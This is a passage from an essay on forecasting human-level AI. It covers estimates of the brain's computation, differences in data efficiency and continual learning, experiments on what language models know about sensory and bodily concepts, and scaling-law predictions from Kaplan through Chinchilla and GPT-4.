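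Understanding the brain may also be too strict a requirement for building AI. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and alter every part of it, the methods did not meaningfully describe how it processed information. Engineers had nonetheless built the chip, so slow progress in brain science is poor evidence of slow progress in AI.

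The biomedical engineer Gerald Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn’t fear the “singularity”*, made a complaint much like Allen's. Rockets improved, he wrote, but astronomers enlarged the known universe faster than rockets could cross it. Similarly, chips may soon hold as many transistors as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists now know that one neuron handles information in a far more complex way than one transistor. Loeb nevertheless expected dense networks of crude, 1950s-style artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete. This is a large concession, because AI research is also a profession, and if crude networks could do most of it, Good's argument would not depend on realistic artificial neurons.

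### Copying a brain

The complexity brake applies much better to brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave as the original brain does. When Chalmers argued that there will be AI, he relied on something like this eventually being possible. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, Allen and Greaves answered such proposals by comparing them to simulating a bird's flight from a complete diagram of its anatomy, which is not enough because one also has to know how the parts work together.

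Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports them. Researchers have had a map of the connections between its 302 neurons since 1986. Carlsmith reported that, as of 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of contexts. Stephen Larson, who works on a project to build one, told him that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does. Christof Koch, then chief scientist of the Allen Institute, said in its *5 unsolved mysteries about the brain* (2019), "We don't even understand the brain of a worm." A wiring map shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how that strength changes with use. It also leaves out chemicals that drift between cells and act on many neurons at once.

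Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 researchers completed a map of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation in which every neuron followed the same simple rule for firing. They used little data beyond the wiring and the transmitter chemical each neuron probably uses. When they activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as happens in a real fly. The simulation did not learn and had no body, but it showed that a map can give correct predictions about some circuits even when the modeller ignores most of the biology.

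A complete map of a mammal's brain is much further off. In 2025, a large American consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, which contained around 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. According to FMAI Hub's *Behind the Largest Human Brain Reconstruction to Date*, the neuroscientist Jeff Lichtman hopes to reconstruct an entire mouse brain, which is roughly 1,000 times the size of his group's latest reconstruction. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger than a mouse's. A singularity within the next few decades would therefore almost certainly have to come from machines that are not copies of a human brain.

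### Counting the brain's operations

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated how powerful a computer would need to be to do the brain's work without copying the brain. He expected cheap machines to have enough power in the 2020s. His calculation (also in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*) starts from the retina, the sheet of cells at the back of the eye. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each with a million points, and to detect edges and motion at every point. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

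Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons instead of by size and got 10¹³. That estimate led him to expect a $10,000 computer with the power of a brain by about 2020 or 2030. The hardware prediction held up well, since by 2020 about $10,000 bought a processor that performs around 10¹⁴ operations a second.

Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. He gave less weight to estimates scaled up from the retina, partly because the rest of the brain may work differently. The method he trusted most counts the signals that cross synapses. The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses, and a signal crosses each one between once every ten seconds and once a second, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings a second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100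 operations to reproduce the effect of each crossing, the whole brain takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at under 10%.

Physics provides a rough check on the highest estimates. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each operation erases at least one bit, this is also the most operations the brain can perform each second. Carlsmith did not consider this argument conclusive, but thought the computation needed to match the brain was unlikely to exceed such a limit.

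All of these numbers are uncertain. Carlsmith is not a neuroscientist, and he warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low estimates. A computer also has to store the strengths of the synapses and move them around quickly, which can be harder than the arithmetic. But the requirement could also be lower, because he was estimating what would be sufficient, and a better design might need far less than the brain does.

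A neuron may also do much more than add up its inputs, which is the best reason to suspect that the count is too low. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to reproduce the output of a detailed computer model of one large cortical cell, given rich patterns of input. They needed seven layers of artificial neurons to do this accurately. The published version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), puts the number at five to eight, and *In the Spotlight*, from their research centre, ELSC, puts the total at 600 to 900 artificial neurons. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. A network with a single hidden layer was enough once that receptor was removed from the model cell.

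This result could greatly raise the estimate. If each of 800 artificial neurons combines a few thousand numbers every millisecond, imitating one cell takes several billion operations a second, and imitating 100 billion cells takes close to 10²¹. But about four-fifths of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs. The network also imitated a simulation under artificial input, and ELSC leaves for future work the question of which of the cell's abilities the brain uses. More importantly, imitating one kind of device with another nearly always takes more operations than the original device performs. A laptop running games for an old console may use dozens of operations for each of the console's, even though the laptop is the more powerful machine.

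### Training runs larger than a lifetime

A person of about thirty has lived for 10⁹ seconds. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. By these estimates, training GPT-4 took about 20 times as many operations as the person's brain has performed, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many.

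Even at 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, the top of his main range, a brain would perform 10²⁶ operations in thirty years, a fifth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The brain would be well ahead only at rates near 10²¹, where its total would be about 2,000 times that of Grok 4's training. So unless the high estimates are right, a lack of raw compute no longer explains why machines don't match people.

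Yet reaching the brain's level of compute did not give AI human-level ability. GPT-4 stored far more facts than any adult knows, but it could not have done an ordinary office job for a month. This counts against the simplest hardware-based forecasts, which assumed that AI would more or less arrive with a computer as powerful as the brain. Moravec and Kurzweil acknowledged that software was needed too, and Carlsmith wrote that creating it might be very hard.

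Comparing a lifetime with a training run also confuses the computation needed to use a system with the computation needed to train it. Training a model takes much more computation than using it once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ operations for one picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train. A child does not start from random parameters as a model does, because evolution has already shaped the brain. A full count of the computation behind an adult's abilities may therefore have to include some of evolution's.

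Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built a forecast around this uncertainty in 2020. She used several "biological anchors", which are guesses based on biology about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, meaning one with an effect on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The lowest anchor was the 10²⁴ operations of a human lifetime. The highest, about 10⁴¹, was an estimate of all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems since neurons first evolved. For the middle anchors, around 10³⁰ to 10³⁶, she assumed that the model would do about as much computation per second as a brain, and calculated the training computation from how much data networks of that size seem to need. This total rises steeply if the model has to act for a long time before anyone can tell whether it did well. Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility, projected falling chip prices, better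 algorithms and growing budgets, and got a median date of about 2050. Two years later she moved it to about 2040.

Yudkowsky attacked this way of forecasting in 2021. He pointed out that the brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Knowing how much of a resource one design uses is little help in predicting how much a very different design will use, unless one already knows how both work. Moravec had wrongly predicted human-level machines by about 2010 from a similar calculation in 1988, which supports Yudkowsky's objection. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for any given ability, so an estimate based on biology can be far too high by the time computers reach it.

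Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky replied that the anchors were meant to give rough bounds on the date, and this is the better way to use them. They span 17 orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range to identify a year, and Cotra's median depended heavily on how she weighted them. GPT-4 exceeded the lifetime anchor twentyfold without being transformative, which counts against the low end, though Cotra had given that anchor little weight. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't support the view that AI is far away, either. He expected it sooner than Cotra did, and if we can't use biology to work out how much compute is enough, we can't use it to show that today's computers fall short.

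### Learning from far less data

If compute does not explain the difference, the way brains learn might. A child hears roughly 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens. At the usual rate of three words to four tokens, that is about 27 trillion words, or some 270,000 times as many as the child hears.

Language models learn more subjects than any thirteen-year-old, including tax law, organic chemistry and a dozen programming languages, so part of their extra text goes into extra knowledge. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, makes the comparison fairer by limiting entrants to about as many words as a child hears. Its best entries in 2023 did better on the organisers' tests of grammar and short-passage comprehension than some models trained on trillions of words. Learning grammar therefore does not seem to require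 that much text, but the tests did not cover the common sense and planning that a thirteen-year-old also has.

Children also see, touch and move. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, about as much data as developers use to train the largest language models. By this estimate, children learn from a large amount of data. But children born blind learn to talk and reason well, so the amount of visual data cannot explain why human learning is efficient.

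Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares how much practice people and machines need to learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed for its self-driving cars. The teenager has already spent about sixteen years watching things move, which makes the comparison less lopsided. But it also suggests that the machines lack a way to reuse so much earlier experience in a new task.

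The gap also matters for the runaway claim. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought told Transformer that he expects AI systems to close it quickly once they can do their own research, because humans prove that efficient learning is possible. An algorithm that learned one field from a few examples could then learn others. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, thinks better algorithms would not be enough, because much of the data does not exist yet. A skilled engineer's knowledge of how to run a huge computing cluster is mostly in their head, and some questions depend on studies nobody has done. Even if every employee of a chip factory wore a camera and narrated the job, he expects collecting the recordings and learning to use them would take months or years.

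Davidson's example supports the possibility claim but is not evidence about speed, since evolution had a very long time to find its learning algorithm. Reed expects the missing data to stretch a takeoff over several more years, not to prevent it. Measured gains in data efficiency so far are small compared with the gap. In 2025 Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford studied how to train language models when text is scarce but computation is unlimited. They trained several models repeatedly on the same text, with stronger safeguards against memorising it, and combined their predictions. This matched their baseline with about a fifth of the data. A fivefold gain is useful when developers are running short of new text, but it would take between seven and eight such gains, multiplied together, to close a 270,000-fold gap.

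### Learning after training ends

Brains also keep learning while they work. The strength of a synapse changes with the activity of the neurons it connects, over periods from less than a second to years. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed once its developer releases it. If a user explains how their office files invoices, the model can follow the explanation as long as it remains in the text the model is processing. In a new conversation, the model starts from the same parameters, without the explanation unless another program has saved a note for it to read.

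Developers can keep training a model while it is in use, but the results are often poor. Training on new material changes parameters that older skills depend on, so the model gets worse at those skills, a problem known since the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT tested a model that read a passage, wrote its own study notes, and updated its parameters by training on them. The researchers rewarded it for notes that later helped it answer questions without the passage. Its accuracy rose from about 33% to 47%, but when it learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones declined.

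Skilled workers need to remember what they learn on the job, so this limitation matters for the trend claim. A model can score well on self-contained tests and still be a poor substitute for an employee with ten years' experience. Written notes may make up for some of this, as they do for people, but they are a poor way to pass on the kind of know-how Dreyfus described.

Fixed parameters are a smaller obstacle to runaway improvement. Machines that did AI research would not each have to learn on the job if they could train a successor on records of their work. The successor would start with everything its predecessors had recorded, and its makers could copy it thousands of times, whereas every human researcher has to learn from infancy. Learning would then happen once per generation of models instead of continuously, at a pace that depends on how long training takes and how much of the work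 leaves a usable record.

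## Experiments on what language models know about a world they have not sensed

A child learns what "rough" means partly by touching rough things, while a language model learns it from the sentences in which the word appears. This difference makes the embodiment argument testable. If meaning depends on having a body, a model trained only on text should do worse on words about touch, taste, movement and feeling than on other words. Even Chalmers would expect something like this, since he accepted that his pure thinker could not fully grasp "red" or "dancing". Psychologists had already collected human ratings to compare with a model's, by asking people how they experience the things that thousands of words refer to.

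### Rating words for touch, taste and movement

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two of these surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on features that do not name a particular sense, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is and how easily one can imagine what it refers to. In the other, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word refers to through six senses (the usual five, plus sensations from inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. The researchers asked four models of the 2023 generation the same questions about some 4,400 words. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM were trained on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini were trained on both text and images.

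The models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers instead asked how strongly "human beings" experience each word. The test therefore measures what a model has learned about people. Someone born without a sense of smell could still answer that people experience flowers by smelling them, so a high score is not evidence that a model experiences anything.

The researchers used the agreement between two people as a benchmark. Across four models and seven non-sensory features, the models' agreement with people was not detectably worse than this benchmark in 16 of 28 comparisons. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement, and all six of those involved GPT-4. It matched people on sight, touch, taste and inner sensations but not on hearing or smell, and on actions of the hand and head but not of the legs, mouth or torso. The benchmark is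 fairly lenient because any two people have their own quirks, whereas a model trained on the writing of millions may answer more like an average person. The failures are therefore stronger evidence than the successes.

Xu and colleagues then compared how people and models group words. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but people's ratings of "pasta", taken together, are closer to their ratings of "noodles". OpenAI's models resembled people slightly less on the senses than on the non-sensory features, and far less on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and on movement, so the finding that movement is hardest comes mainly from OpenAI's models.

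An earlier version, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), gives the correlations for some individual features. A correlation of 1 here means a model ranks the words exactly as people do, and 0 means no relation. Both OpenAI models scored above 0.9 on pleasantness. On actions of the foot and leg, GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and GPT-4 scored 0.58. GPT-4 improved most on features related to sight, scoring 0.76 on sight itself, compared with 0.27 for GPT-3.5.

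Training on images may not be what gave GPT-4 its advantage over GPT-3.5, though the published study offers some evidence that it was. In that study, the strength of a feature's link to sight explained about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, most of which OpenAI has not disclosed. Xu and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-V3, which did about as well as GPT-4 even though DeepSeek trained it on text alone. They cite this result as further evidence that models struggle with the senses, but they do not discuss the model's text-only training.

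They offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may seldom write about it, since nobody needs to be told which limbs they use to climb stairs, or concepts of movement may depend on having moved. Developers could add the missing information to the training data if the first explanation is right, but no amount of text would be enough if the second is.

### How much of the world is in text

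Other researchers have looked for this information inside the models instead of asking for ratings. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' representations of colour words with a standard map of how people perceive colours. Words for colours that look alike tended to have similar representations. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models the names of places and fitted a simple formula that converted the models' internal activity into latitude and longitude. The formula also roughly located places they had not used to fit it. Nobody had shown the models a map, but people often write about which places are near each other.

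Much cruder tools can recover sensory knowledge from text. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in text. For each sense and body part, they fitted a linear formula to people's ratings of nine-tenths of the words and used it to predict the rest. The predictions correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 on average, from 0.39 for taste to 0.78 for sight. For example, the formula predicted a taste rating of 3.0 out of 5 for "breakfast", which people rated 4.5. Taste had the lowest correlation partly because most words have almost no connection to taste, so their ratings differ little.

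For sight, a simple formula did far better in Chinese than GPT-3.5 did in English, although GPT-3.5 is a vastly larger system. The formula had an advantage because it was fitted to thousands of human ratings. This suggests that GPT-3.5 had much of the information but was poor at turning it into a number from 0 to 5.

If so, a model should improve quickly when someone shows it how people use the scale. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini further training (fine-tuning) on people's ratings of 2,358 English words, then tested it on 1,572 other words. The match between its groupings of words and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The fine-tuning included no ratings of the test words, so most of what the model needed to group them as people do must already have been in its parameters.

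Wu and colleagues trained a second version only on sensory ratings of Dutch words. Its match on English words still rose to 0.58, and its match on movement rose from 0.11 to 0.35, although its training included no movement ratings. When they trained the model on multiple-choice questions about perception instead, its ratings hardly improved.

Fine-tuning therefore closes much of the gap in ratings, though less of it for taste, where the correlation reached only 0.56. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a reorganisation of the model's concepts towards more embodied ones. A more modest explanation also fits their data, which is that the model probably had not learned to use the scale as people do. Before fine-tuning, its ratings for sight correlated with people's at −0.08, slightly worse than guessing. But GPT-4o-mini can describe photographs, and it is hard to believe that such a system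 has no idea which things people can see. A defender of embodiment can fairly reply that people with bodies supplied the ratings used for fine-tuning, as they did the original training text.

### What comes to mind, and what a model can rate

Rating tasks tell the model which aspect of a word to consider. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) also tested what models produce without that guidance. They repeated, with 21 models, an experiment in which people listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. For "art", someone might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The researchers gave the models the same instructions for 293 nouns and asked for four properties each time. They sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social matters, and verbal associations. They then measured how closely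 the mix of answers for each word matched the mix people gave.

The best model's answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, while the researchers estimated that the answers of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. All the models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, but for different words. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people, even though they came from different companies.

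The same models did much better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76. Chlapanis and colleagues put the human ceiling for this task at about 0.89 in the main text but at 0.78 in an appendix. If the lower figure is correct, the best model did almost as well as people.

| Model | Listing properties | Rating on named dimensions |
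|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| Human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.78 or 0.89 |

The number before each "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. Larger models were better at rating, mainly because they did better on the senses. Google's Gemma scored −0.09 at 4 billion parameters and 0.70 at 27 billion, and Meta's Llama scored −0.16 at 8 billion and 0.73 at 70 billion. Size did not help with listing or with ratings for movement, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12. But the test had only one question about movement. It asked how far a word relates to "self-motion", an odd phrase that models may have interpreted differently.

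The listing gap is probably real, though the ceiling makes it look larger than it is. A group's average smooths out individual quirks, so no single person's list would correlate with it at 0.97. In a second listing experiment, with 236 other abstract words and about 30 people per word, the best model reached 0.36 against a ceiling of 0.91. By the standard formula for the reliability of averages, one person's list in that experiment would correlate with the group's at only about 0.48. The best model still falls short of that, even though a model's score combines ten runs, which should give it an advantage over one person. The gap also appears for concrete words, where the best model reached only 0.53 against a human ceiling above 0.9, although the researchers describe it as specific to abstract concepts.

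Listing properties leaves more for the model to choose than rating a word does. To rate "justice" for emotion, it only has to judge how two given ideas are related, and people have written plenty about that. To list four properties, it has to pick them from thousands of candidates. People seem to draw on occasions they remember, such as being cheated or watching a trial, while a model trained to predict words tends to produce the ones that usually accompany "justice", such as "law" and "fairness". Later training to give helpful answers may push it further towards dictionary definitions. The instructions may matter too. Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models what came to mind, and a model might do better if asked what a typical person would list.

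They also searched the internal activity of two Gemma models for information missing from the models' answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. For most dimensions, including sensory dimensions on which the models' own ratings were poor, they found a feature whose activity correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. Picking the best of many features inflates these correlations, but chance alone is unlikely to produce correlations that high across hundreds of words.

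To test whether the features affected behaviour, the researchers forced them to stay highly active while the smaller Gemma model listed properties. The model then listed more properties of the matching kind. Some features also responded to unrelated words, so they do not correspond exactly to human concepts. Still, the model's ratings alone would have suggested that it knew almost nothing about the senses. This supports Pavlick's (2023) warning, in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, that a model's successes and failures on tests are weak evidence of its underlying competence until researchers know how it works inside.

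These experiments also weaken the case that training on images is what matters. Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, which was trained on text, scored 0.81 on the sensory ratings, while Qwen3-VL 8B, a model of the same size also trained on images, scored 0.30. The two models differ in other ways, so this does not show that images do harm. It does show that a model can score well without training on images, and that such training does not guarantee a high score. Most leading developers now train their models on images, so objections to text-only learning no longer apply to those models.

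### Human-like concepts and competent work

Supporters of embodied cognition can point out that models fail roughly where their theory predicts. In both sets of ratings, even the newest and largest models have trouble with movement. Models also need far more language than a child hears to learn only part of what the child learns by handling things. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, take the results as evidence that human concepts combine language with sensory experience, which may well be true regardless of what machines turn out to be able to do.

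On the other reading, models gain much of this knowledge indirectly, from text by people with bodies, as Chalmers suggested. People born blind learn a good deal about colour from language, though they have other senses to help them. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports experiments in which models had to name thousands of everyday objects from descriptions. The researchers concluded that predicting language is enough to produce human-like concepts. *Language writ large* accepts that language models have no sensory grounding, but suggests that some of their coherence comes from constraints in language itself that appear at a large enough scale. Ciaccio and Rinaldi acknowledge that if language encodes rich sensory information, the boundary between the two kinds of knowledge blurs.

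For sight and touch, the second reading fits the evidence better, because word embeddings, fine-tuning and larger models all recover knowledge that earlier models seemed to lack. The question is still open for movement. Fine-tuning on English ratings raised scores for every kind of movement above 0.56 on new words, so text contains a fair amount of information about movement, but larger models have not become better at expressing it without fine-tuning.

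Neither reading settles how well a machine without a body can work. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the most capable models in the listing experiment, yet its lists were less human-like than those of Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop. If competent work required human-like associations, we would expect the more capable model to have more of them. A critic could answer that the associations of all 21 models are less human-like than full human ability requires. That is a guess unless the critic can name tasks on which the shortfall matters and models stop improving. Handling unfamiliar objects is a more promising candidate than mathematics or programming, and experiments with robots would test it more directly than any questionnaire.

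## Scaling experiments: how model performance depends on size, data and compute

Scaling experiments are the best evidence that defenders of extrapolation have. They measure how machines without bodies perform as developers make them larger, so they bear on the suspicion that such machines must stop improving at some point. Since 2020, researchers have trained series of small models that differ mainly in size, amount of training text and compute, fitted a formula to the results, and used it to predict how well a much larger model would do. They then trained the larger model to check the prediction. Kurzweil could not test his curves this way, because nobody can repeat the twentieth century with different inputs.

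The formulas, called scaling laws, predict a model's *loss*, which measures how badly it guesses the next token. If the model assigned probability *p* to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 10% gives 2.30. Researchers average the loss over many tokens and express it in nats.

### The bitter lesson

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the general argument for relying on scale in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that exploit computation ultimately work best, "by a large margin". Researchers kept building their own knowledge of a problem into their programs because this helped within a single project. Meanwhile, computation kept getting cheaper, and simpler methods that could use more of it overtook these programs. In chess, brute-force search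 on specialised hardware beat programs built around human chess knowledge (Econlib, *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*).

But Sutton's evidence consists of past successes in chess, Go, speech recognition and image recognition. In all four, it is easy to check whether the program got the right answer, and the lesson may not extend to problems where it isn't. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the lesson but asks how far it extends. Sutton also gave no rate of improvement, so his argument can't be used to predict how much better a model will get with ten times the compute.

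### From Kaplan to GPT-4

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured that rate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 parameters and 1.5 billion and found that loss followed a power law, meaning that each doubling of an input multiplies the loss by the same factor. Doubling the parameters multiplied it by 0.95, as long as there was enough text, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, which changed by only a few percent when they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40. Other groups have found much the same slope. According to a survey in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), nearly all studies that fit this simple kind of curve find that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

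Kaplan and colleagues wrongly advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and found that size and text should grow by the same factor. The earlier experiments had used the same training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

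Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. Their company, DeepMind, had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. They predicted that the same compute would produce a better model if they made it a quarter of the size and trained it on four times as much text. The resulting model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest model in their experiments. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Most developers at the time were competing to build the largest model, so the prediction could easily have failed.

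A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described the best-known test. The company fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without looking at any partial results, it used the curve to predict GPT-4's final loss on code that was not in the training data. The prediction was accurate, but OpenAI checked it itself and disclosed neither the model's size nor its compute.

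The Marin Community has since done something similar in public with its Delphi suite, which includes 81 small training runs and seven larger ones. The largest run used 333 times as much compute as the largest of the 81. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the team's own forecasts of loss for the seven larger runs were off by 0.018 nats on average, or about 1% of a typical loss. Such laws also appear outside language. In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists forecast the loss of five models of particle collisions, at up to 113 times the compute used in the fit, and every forecast was within 1%.

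The reason loss falls so regularly is less certain. Millidge (2025), in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves*, attributes the regularity to the data. Text and images contain a few very common patterns and a long tail of rarer ones, whose importance declines as a power law. A network learns the common patterns first, then progressively rarer ones. This would explain why the network's shape matters so little. It would also mean that a scaling law describes progress on a particular body of data and could change if the data did.

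### A worked example

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their results in one formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because nobody can be certain how a sentence will continue. The next term is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is that from training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* set the size of these two terms, and *α* and *β* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The two terms make up the reducible loss, which developers can lower.

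The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28. Increasing both Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and its 1.4 trillion training tokens tenfold would take a hundred times the compute. The parameter term would shrink to 10^−0.34, or 46%, of its former value and the text term to 10^−0.28, or 52%, so the reducible loss would fall by about half.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI later corrected the constants in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph. The original constants fitted these points badly, partly because Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponents and partly because, as one of the lead authors confirmed, their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected constants are *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, *α* = 0.3478 and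 *β* = 0.3658.

| | Published constants | Corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss, Chinchilla | 0.247 | 0.157 |
| Reducible loss, 100 times the compute | 0.124 | 0.069 |
| Total loss, Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Total loss, 100 times the compute | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The correction supports Hoffmann's practical advice. The original constants implied that developers should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20 and the team's other two methods also gave about 20. The corrected constants agree with those two methods.

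Halving the reducible loss lowers the total loss by only about 6% with the published constants and 4% with the corrected ones. With the published constants, the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from about 14% to 16%. Whether this matters depends on which tokens the model gets better at. Many tokens are easy for any model and many others are impossible to guess, so a small improvement on average can include a large one on the few tokens that depend on following an argument.

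### Fits that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

The table also shows that two fits can give similar losses for existing models but different predictions for future ones. The published and corrected constants give nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla, but the part of that loss that developers could still remove is over 50% larger under the published constants. Over the range of the small runs, a loss curve that falls slowly toward a low floor can look like one that falls quickly toward a high floor.

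Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how serious this problem is. They took four sets of training runs from earlier studies, fitted Hoffmann's formula in the usual way, and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well. They then extrapolated to 300 times the largest compute in each set. The fits' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the set. Some of the difference arose because the usual fitting method does not find the best constants. But in an artificial example, two fits both within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

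This makes Delphi's result more impressive but less reassuring. When *Meta Models* fitted Hoffmann's formula directly to the 81 small runs, the formula's predictions for the larger runs were off by 0.149 nats on average, eight times the error of the team's own forecast. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in compute lowered the loss by less than 0.149 nats. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but an error this large could exceed the effect a forecaster is trying to predict. *Skaling* (2026) changes how the formula combines model size and data. In one test, this cut the error on the most distant predictions to about a sixth, but in another it hardly helped.

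Extrapolating by a factor of several hundred can therefore work, but only with a consistent training method and a well-chosen formula, and nobody can be sure of either until the larger model exists. A forecaster should give a range that widens the further the forecast goes beyond the data.

### From loss to abilities

The weakest step in the argument from scaling laws is the inference that a model with lower loss, which predicts text better, will also be better at useful tasks. In 2022 it looked as if that improvement might be unpredictable. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and listed dozens of examples. On three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then did much better at about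 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models improved similarly at about 10²³.

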